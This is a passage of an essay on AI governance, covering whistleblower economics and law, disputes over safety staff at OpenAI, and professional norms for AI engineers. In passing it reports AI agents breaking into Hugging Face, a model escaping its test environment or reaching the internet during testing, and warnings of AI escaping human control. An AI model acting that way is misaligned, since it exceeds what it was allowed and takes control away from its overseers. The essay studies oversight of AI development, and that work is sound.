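In banking, how strictly a company is judged depends partly on which regulator examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors who took turns, under a set rule, examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no sign that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They linked the leniency partly to concern for the local economy, and to some extent to smaller resources. California could face the same temptation to be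 lenient because so many AI companies are based there, while New York and Illinois have less to lose by being strict.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority that embedded evaluators lack. Even with that authority, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too deferential to the banks they supervised, according to a review it commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis.

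### What regulators don't know

Even a regulator that hasn't been captured by industry may not know what to ask for. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved. The agency could have demanded the facts, but it didn't know that anyone had withheld them.

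More inspections don't necessarily solve this problem. In a second experiment in Gujarat, run alongside the audit reform, Duflo and the same colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. They reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance improved only slightly. Officials found more of the worst polluters when they chose which plants to visit, because they already had some idea which ones to suspect.

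Random inspections make it harder for a captured official to keep inspectors away from a favoured company, but they waste effort on companies that have done nothing wrong. An AI regulator with a small staff will therefore need leads on which companies to inspect. At the invented company, the best lead would come from the engineer who ran the failed tests.

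## Employees who report problems

The engineer who ran the invented company's failed tests already knows what an inspector might need months to find out, and knows it before the launch, when a report can still prevent the harm. Yet employees exposed only about one in six of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues traced. A likely reason is that reporting mostly benefits other people, while the employee suffers the consequences.

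### The engineer's choice

Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year and will receive shares worth $1.2 million by staying for a few more years. Dismissal would cost the engineer those shares and about $300,000 in pay during the search for another job, or $1.5 million altogether. If the engineer reports the flaw to a regulator, there is a 40 per cent chance that the company will identify and dismiss the engineer, which is an expected cost of $600,000. The engineer has also signed a confidentiality agreement, which adds a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $1 million, or another $50,000 in expected cost. The total expected cost is $650,000, more than a year and a half's pay.

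If the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of acting in time, the report prevents an average of $250 million of the $500 million in harm. The engineer receives none of that money, so an engineer who cares only about money will stay silent, even though society would gain hundreds of dollars for each dollar the engineer lost by reporting. An engineer willing to give up about a quarter of a cent to spare strangers a dollar of harm will report.

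The company's calculation changes even if the engineer never reports anything. Suppose outsiders have a 15 per cent chance of discovering the flaw, and the managers think there is a separate 20 per cent chance that the engineer will expose it. The chance of discovery, p, is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. If discovery would cost the company $200 million, it expects to lose $64 million by launching with the flaw, so it pays $40 million for the fix.

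Paying for the engineer's silence could cost the company less than fixing the problem. Lowering p by one percentage point saves the company $2 million, so paying the engineer $2 million to stay silent is profitable if it lowers p by more than one point.

### Ways to raise a concern

| Action | Who hears | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it internally | Managers, sometimes the board | They can ignore it, and they now know who is worried |
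| Tell an authorised evaluator | Outside experts | The company decides what staff may share |
| Report to an authority | A regulator or attorney general | It may have no power over lawful conduct |
| Go public | Everyone, including rivals | Little legal protection, and a risk of revealing secrets |
| Resign | Nobody, unless the person explains why | The person loses access, and confidentiality duties continue |

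Raising the problem internally is usually the best first step. If the managers have misjudged the failed tests, a clear explanation may change their minds. But if they understand the tests and want to launch anyway, the engineer has only warned them that a report to the regulator may follow. If the warning raises the chance of dismissal after such a report from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected cost of reporting rises from $650,000 to $950,000.

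### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement is much harder to justify because it also covers opinions and facts that are already public.

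In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

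The letter didn't describe any specific dangerous act, so readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were withholding evidence or had only a general worry. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the letter in a pattern seen earlier at Meta, Google and Twitter. In that pattern, a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, gradually loses interest in their work, and dissolves the team in a reorganisation when some of them speak out.

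Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI says its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports may also go to the board's audit committee. This process could work well for a complaint about a rogue manager but is less suitable for one about a launch that the company's leaders want.

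In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether the company protected its own.

### Resignations in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, but didn't accuse the company of a specific violation. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. That decision was public, so her objection didn't depend on confidential evidence.

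Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much larger effect. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days and credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of New York's city council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing alongside AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

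Coxon warned that AI could escape human control, a danger that Anthropic discusses openly. A warning like this can lead to laws that punish misconduct more severely, but it does little to raise the chance that outsiders will discover a particular flaw.

A more specific accusation can be hard to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes an earlier resignation over OpenAI's economic research. OpenAI replied that it had expanded that research. The accusation and the reply could both be true, since a company can publish more studies while holding back the unflattering ones.

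### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 8 October the three published a letter, and each gave an account of what OpenAI had told them. Koch and two co-authors report these accounts, as does *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

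| Researcher | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator of the break-in | How Korbak had communicated with METR |
| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email |

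Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason only orally, and that talking to METR "was my job". Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. The letter denies that the researchers leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site. It also says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

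OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

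Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has tolerated similar conduct by other employees.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have told METR more than OpenAI's procedures allowed while believing that the job required it. An independent investigator could compare the messages with the written procedures. A company has some reason not to publish accusations against former employees, but it could still show the evidence to an investigator in confidence.

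The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI can't have dismissed the researchers to stop METR's report on the break-in, because METR had published it weeks earlier. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside evaluators could see. The work continued under a new agreement that OpenAI signed with METR in November, though the assignment was narrow.

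The dismissals may silence other employees even if they were justified. Suppose an engineer with $1.5 million to lose used to think that talking frankly to an evaluator carried a 5 per cent risk of dismissal, and now thinks the risk is 20 per cent. The expected cost of a frank conversation has risen from $75,000 to $300,000. OpenAI could lower that cost by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators.

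### What the law protects and leaves out

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tested the model would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the results would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

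SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not those who report to a newspaper. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The invented company's flaw would cause $500 million in harm, so the engineer's warning might not qualify.

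SB 53 gives the engineer another option. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation of the law. If the company promised in its framework not to launch a model that fails this test, the law protects the engineer who reports such a launch. Employees of a company with a vague framework therefore have fewer violations they can safely report.

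Federal law has a similar gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Once Anthropic or OpenAI lists its shares, the Act could protect staff who report that the company misled investors about safety. It would not protect staff who report a danger that the company had disclosed accurately.

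Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct behind it is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee, but the bill would if the employee reasonably believed the danger was real. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

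In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text. The protections will become law through this bill only if the final text includes them and Congress passes it.

Even a good law may not help an employee who can't prove why the company acted against them. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these complaints and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

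Experience in finance suggests that employees rarely win such cases. Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that only 3.6 per cent of people who sought protection under Sarbanes-Oxley won at the first stage during the law's first three years. Some of the others no doubt had weak cases, but a legal right does little to reduce an engineer's risk in reporting a problem if claims under it so rarely succeed.

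### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape, and a rival could copy an expensive training method if it were published. Secrecy can also make internal discussion more honest. If engineers expect every memo to reach the press, they may stop writing down their doubts, and the directors will know even less.

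Employees who report problems can also be wrong, because they see only part of the evidence and may be overconfident. A false alarm could delay a useful product and lead the company to spend $40 million on a fix it didn't need.

These arguments are strong against publishing everything but much weaker against reporting confidentially to a regulator. Officials can examine a training method without giving it to a competitor, and they can ask the company for its side before they act. American trade-secret law already lets employees disclose secrets to the government in confidence when they report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend that exception to reports of serious dangers that break no law.

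Going public is easier to justify when the danger is serious and regulators have failed to act or lack the power to do so. Even then, the engineer can usually describe the failed test and the company's decision without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

### Anonymous channels

An anonymous channel lowers an engineer's risk of retaliation without requiring anyone to prove that retaliation occurred. SB 53 requires large developers to provide one inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter. These updates reduce the chance that middle managers will suppress a warning.

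Evidence from other industries suggests, but does not prove, that internal reporting helps companies avoid legal trouble. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of reporting hotlines. Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or employees at well-run companies may be more willing to report them.

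Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems outside their companies. Since 1976, NASA has collected their confidential reports and removed their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting to it. AI companies could use a similar system to share near misses, such as a model that reached the internet during a test. The system would be less useful against managers who had deliberately launched a flawed model.

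Anonymity also fails when few people know about the problem. If only four employees saw the failed tests, the company will have only four suspects, even if the report is unsigned.

### Financial rewards

Rewards can make reporting worthwhile for employees who expect to be identified. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

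Dyck and colleagues found good evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This is most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees uncovered 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in the study, but only 14 per cent of frauds in industries where such lawsuits were unavailable. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large. The researchers also found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits.

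Rewards for whistleblowers may also prevent misconduct. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws. It estimated that the new rewards reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by roughly 12 to 22 per cent.

Reporting would cost the invented company's engineer an expected $650,000 and have a 50 per cent chance of success, so the engineer would need a reward of $1.3 million to break even. If the company paid $100 million in penalties, even a 10 per cent share would be $10 million. But 30 per cent of California's maximum fine for a single violation would be only $300,000. A percentage reward would therefore do little to encourage reporting under the state AI laws unless the fines were much larger.

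A percentage reward is also worth nothing when the conduct is dangerous but legal, because there is no fine to share. A public fund could pay a fixed award in these cases, though someone would have to judge how serious the danger was. Large rewards might tempt employees to go straight to the government with problems that their managers would have fixed. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules address this by letting people report internally first. If they then contact the commission within 120 days, it treats their report as if it had arrived on the day they reported internally. An AI law could copy that rule, perhaps with a shorter deadline for dangers that could cause harm within days.

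## Norms for engineers

Legal protection and rewards make it easier for one engineer to report a problem. An engineer also has less to fear if everyone else on the team would report it too, because a company can't easily dismiss them all. Whether the others would report it depends partly on the norms engineers share.

### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should follow it too.

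Suppose the invented company's engineers have a rule against leaving failed tests out of launch summaries. The rule could be a law, a company policy, a personal conviction, a norm, or several of these at once.

| Kind of rule | Why an engineer follows it | If colleagues stop following it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The state can punish a breach | The duty remains |
| Company policy | The employer can discipline staff | The duty remains until the employer changes the policy |
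| Personal conviction | The engineer thinks it is right | The engineer follows it anyway |
| Norm | Colleagues follow it and disapprove of those who don't | The engineer loses the main reason to follow it |

Bicchieri argues that a norm can change a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. People who prefer to be careful if others are careful only have to guess what the others will do.

Engineers can misjudge what their colleagues are willing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, every engineer on a team might be willing to delay a launch while believing that the others would not. An anonymous poll could correct that mistake with little effort.

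People can also evade a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites a report on the Ik, a starving people who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't want to report a failed test can avoid running the test.

### Davis's argument for professional codes

Michael Davis, a philosopher who studies engineering ethics, argued in 1991 that a professional code is an agreement among engineers that protects each of them from pressure to cut corners. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) imagine engineering without a code. An engineer who refuses to do something profitable but dangerous could then object only as a private person, and the employer could treat the objection as a personal quirk and find a replacement who doesn't share it. But if engineers generally put public safety first, the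 replacement will object too.

Suppose the invented company needs an engineer to approve the launch, and four others could replace the one who refuses. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that they all refuse is 6 per cent. If a norm raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 90 per cent, the chance that all four refuse rises to 66 per cent. But if the company has twenty possible replacements, the chance that they all refuse is 12 per cent even with the norm, so a norm that most engineers follow may still fail to stop a launch.

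Davis's main example is Robert Lund, the head of engineering at the company that made Challenger's boosters. Lund dropped his objection to the launch after his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, Lund let down the engineers whose conduct had made it possible to refuse such requests. It doesn't matter whether he had ever promised to follow a code. In *Ethics and engineering*, Davis gives the profession's reply to an engineer who says he never promised: "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

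This is a good argument that Lund acted unfairly, since he could not have wanted every engineer to make the same exception. But it doesn't show that following the code was in his interest, because a selfish engineer does best by breaking the code while everyone else follows it. Luegenbiehl and Davis also accept that a code gives engineers a professional reason to act only if engineers generally follow it. They take the unanimous advice of Lund's engineers against launching as evidence that engineers did, but one meeting is weak evidence about a whole profession.

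A code also has to protect the right people. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to treat the client's or employer's interest as their first obligation. Later codes made the safety of "the public" paramount without defining the term. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that if it means everyone at once, hardly any danger qualifies, and if it means anyone at all, engineers could never build an aeroplane. Davis defines the public as people who lack the information, skill or time to protect themselves from an engineer's work. By this definition, a customer who can't see the failed tests needs protection as much as a pedestrian does.

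### Medicine as a model

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, want to give AI developers the protection that doctors have. In their example, developers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and their managers respond with indifference or threaten to replace them. They propose making AI development a single profession. Anyone developing medium- or high-risk AI would need a licence, national organisations would maintain registers and a professional code, and developers who behaved unethically could lose their licences.

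Strümke and colleagues think this would also help with competition between companies, since a company can't get ahead through unethical work if nobody will do it. They accept that the effect is uncertain and that laws on companies are still necessary.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that ethical principles will work as well in AI as they have in medicine. The comparison is weak in several respects.

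| Feature | Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Doctors need one to practise | Developers generally don't |
| Main duty | To an identifiable patient | To an employer, while users and bystanders have competing interests |
| Power to exclude | Losing a licence can end a career | An expelled member of a professional body can keep working |
| Replacements | Another doctor needs the same licence | Another developer needs none, and software can do much of the work |

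Legislators could require engineers to hold a licence that they can lose for unethical work. If this threat raised each engineer's chance of refusing such work from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that all twenty possible replacements would refuse would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. Mittelstadt suggests first licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

Medicine's duty to the patient is harder to carry over to AI engineering. A doctor usually knows who will suffer from a mistake, whereas an engineer who skips a fix may never learn whom the flaw hurt. The interests of the people affected can also conflict, as when an employer wants a hiring tool to be fast and a rejected applicant wants it to be fair, so a duty to "the user" wouldn't settle what the engineer should do. Medicine also took a long time to develop its norms, and made some of its most important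 reforms only after abuses that included Nazi experiments on prisoners.

AI engineers differ in how easily a company can replace them. Leading researchers are scarce, which is why OpenAI's staff could force its board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023. But a company can increasingly give routine work to AI. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. An engineer who refuses to write a feature may therefore delay it by only a few minutes.

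For this reason, it would make more sense to require a licence for approving a release than for writing code. This would also make it easier to decide who needs one, which Strümke and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. But the person approving the release has to notice what is wrong with it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises the possibility that developers who rely on coding agents become less likely to identify ethical problems, and calls for research on this.

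### Whether codes change decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 dilemmas. The researchers told about half of them that the company had strong ethical standards, and showed the rest the ACM code. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions.

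One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars pollute less when it detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing about the scandal may have discouraged them, but students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

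The groups were small enough that the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, and the comparison group had heard that the company valued ethics. Most importantly, only reading a code doesn't tell an engineer what colleagues will do, so the experiment tested the text of a code rather than the kind of agreement Davis describes.

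Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that fits this interpretation. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) mentions that general codes also give too little guidance on particular development decisions, and cites a proposal for teams to deliberate about ethics together.

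### What ethics staff can do

Many AI companies have hired people to work on ethics. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Co-workers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but launch deadlines usually came first. Managers wanted numbers, though the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the staff relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

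Some employees found ways around these obstacles. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Another employee left a company because he expected he would have to blow the whistle some day and saw no protection for whistleblowers.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years. They too had little authority over products, and made the most progress when they could present a concern as a regulatory or product quality issue. This suggests that ethics staff will struggle most with harm that is legal and falls on third parties, because fixing it neither satisfies a regulator nor improves the product for customers.

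The problem extends to ordinary engineers, according to the University of Manchester's announcement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). It summarises *Who Governs the Builders?*, a paper based on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify risks and describe the safeguards they wanted, but often lacked the power to introduce them. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, concludes that more intensive training for engineers won't make the difference. The announcement doesn't state how many engineers took part, and the researchers plan a larger survey.

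Interviews like these can show how ethics work fails, but not how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the worst cases may be missing. The people who talked had some reason to blame their employers. None of the three studies compared the harm done by products that ethics staff had reviewed with the harm done by those they had not.

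Still, the studies agree that engineers lack power more often than they lack awareness. Norms for engineers should therefore change what happens at a launch, not just remind people to be good.

### Passing on known risks unsoftened

When a company hides a flaw, or its directors never hear of one, the most useful norm is to record known risks and pass them on in the original words. The engineer writes a paragraph stating which test failed, how often, who could get hurt and what remains unknown. Managers can add their own view but can't edit the paragraph.

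If the managers' estimate of a risk is lower than the engineer's, the directors see both figures and can ask why they differ. If bad news had to pass through three people to reach the directors, and the norm also raised each person's chance of passing it on from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance that it reaches the directors would rise from 51 to 86 per cent.

Written warnings create legal risk because they can become evidence in court, so lawyers may tell engineers to raise concerns by phone instead. Engineers may also protect themselves by recording every fault, however trivial. If directors have time to read ten warnings and receive two hundred in no particular order, each has only a 5 per cent chance of being read. Engineers therefore have to rank the risks, and colleagues should disapprove of burying a serious warning among trivial ones as much as leaving it out.

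### Fixing release criteria in advance

Managers who want to launch can nearly always find a measure on which the model did well. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of five reasonable tests, and the results are independent. If the managers choose the decisive test after seeing the results, they have an 83 per cent chance of finding one the model passed, compared with 30 per cent if they must choose the test beforehand.

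Engineers can counter this bias by refusing to start the final tests until the company has written down what would stop the launch. Someone without a stake in the launch should then judge the results. That person shouldn't receive a launch bonus or have worked on the model, since Spamann's experiment suggests that people keep favouring a side after they stop representing it.

Strict criteria will delay some safe models. If a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one, and a needless three-month delay could cost the invented company $40 million. The company can reduce this cost by deciding in advance when to repeat a test. For problems that no test covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, it could automatically add another week of tests whenever testers are uneasy about a model.

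The norm is most likely to fail just before a launch, when the company finds its own criteria inconvenient. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement about a week before releasing the first model the requirement applied to. A company may have a good reason for such a change, so the norm should allow it, but only if the independent judge agrees and the company records the reason.

### Stating who bears the harm

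Better information won't change the directors' decision if an accurate calculation favours the harmful choice. Engineers can still insist that every launch proposal list who would bear the harm, how large it might be and whether those people have any dealings with the company. For the flaw that hurts bystanders, the proposal would give both the $30 million the company expects to lose and the $500 million of harm bystanders could suffer.

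This makes ethical fading less likely, since it is harder to forget people whom the proposal mentions. It can also raise the company's expected loss. If a court or the public would punish the company more severely because its directors had read that sentence, the loss if the problem were discovered might rise from $100 million to $150 million. With a 0.3 probability of discovery, the expected loss would then be $45 million, and the $40 million fix would be worth making.

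Unfortunately, this also gives managers a reason to ban the sentence. If they can't, they may replace it with a formula such as "some users may be affected", an example of what the Manchester researchers call "compliance theatre". Engineers can resist by refusing to approve a proposal that doesn't name a group and give at least a rough range for the harm. But directors can still ignore an honest estimate and launch, so this is probably the weakest of the norms unless the law makes companies pay for harm to outsiders.

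### Acting with engineers at rival companies

In the race with a competitor, the fix cost the invented company $90 million, including $50 million in business lost during the delay. If engineers at both companies refused to approve a model with a known serious flaw, neither company could assume the other would rush. Each would then expect to lose less business by delaying, so it would be under less pressure to skip the fix. Engineers at rival companies should therefore adopt the same release criteria and publicly support colleagues elsewhere who apply them.

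Joint action takes time and can be legally risky, although a shared safety standard is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to delay products. The norm also fails if one important developer ignores it or if companies can move the work to another country.

Employees of rival AI companies have already acted together. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, as Anthropic had. The letter didn't stop OpenAI from making a deal with the Pentagon. A company can ignore such a request more easily than it can ignore employees who refuse to do the work.

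### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action so far is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

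The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the signatories as verified. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

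The statement probably strengthened what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, about what others think should be done, more than empirical expectations, about what others will do. An engineer at Meta who worries about the pace of AI now knows that many people at rival companies think the world should be able to slow it down. This corrects the kind of mistake the landlords made. But the signatories didn't promise to refuse any work, so the engineer still can't expect them to stop if a slowdown is needed.

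Senior executives' involvement also makes the signatures harder to interpret, because signing is safe when the chief executive has signed. By contrast, six of the 13 people behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous. The new statement is therefore better evidence of widespread concern than of willingness to make sacrifices. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a company response in which OpenAI supported the statement's aim but placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

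Six weeks later, the heads of several leading companies endorsed a slowdown. The employees may have made that easier, but the break-ins and the public alarm that followed may have too.

Engineers could go further with a conditional pledge to withhold approval from any model that fails an agreed safety test. The pledge would take effect only once, say, 60 per cent of the qualified engineers at each leading company had signed. Until then nobody would risk a job, and afterwards each signatory would know that most of the others had made the same promise. Someone independent would have to keep the list confidential and check that the signatories were qualified. The pledge could still fail if the remaining 40 per cent were willing to approve the model, so it would work best if a release needed the approval of several engineers.

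### Whether norms shift blame onto engineers

Mittelstadt warns that codes for individuals draw attention to unethical developers and away from unethical companies and business models. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems already took personal risks, and that the risks were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. A company could increase these risks by adopting a code, ignoring its engineers' warnings and then blaming them for approving the product.

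This is a strong objection to any norm that expects one engineer to stop a launch. It is weaker against a norm that many engineers follow, because such a norm is meant to spread a risk that a lone objector would otherwise bear. Without norms, engineers would face the same dilemmas and have to rely on conscience and luck. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes practitioners as neither passive carriers of institutional expectations nor fully autonomous. That seems right, since an engineer can't choose the company's business model but can decide whether to delete a sentence from a report.

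Each person's duty should match their power. When a test fails, the engineer has to record it and make sure the directors receive the record. The directors have to decide whether to launch, and sign their names to the decision and the reasons for it. If the engineer has done this and the directors launch anyway, only the directors have broken the norm. The company should remain liable whoever is at fault, as employers generally are when employees cause harm through carelessness at work.

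Companies may also try to blame their software. *(No) Separation of Concerns* proposes an experiment to test whether phrases such as "the agent decided" make people hold vendors and deployers less responsible. A norm against such phrases in incident reports would take little effort to follow, since engineers could instead write who gave the agent its task and who approved its access.

The burden on individuals will still be uneven. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed described the pressure on ethics staff who have to tell a team to cancel a launch, although they are often too junior to make that decision. Companies could give this job to senior staff and rotate it among them, so that the same few people don't always have to do it.
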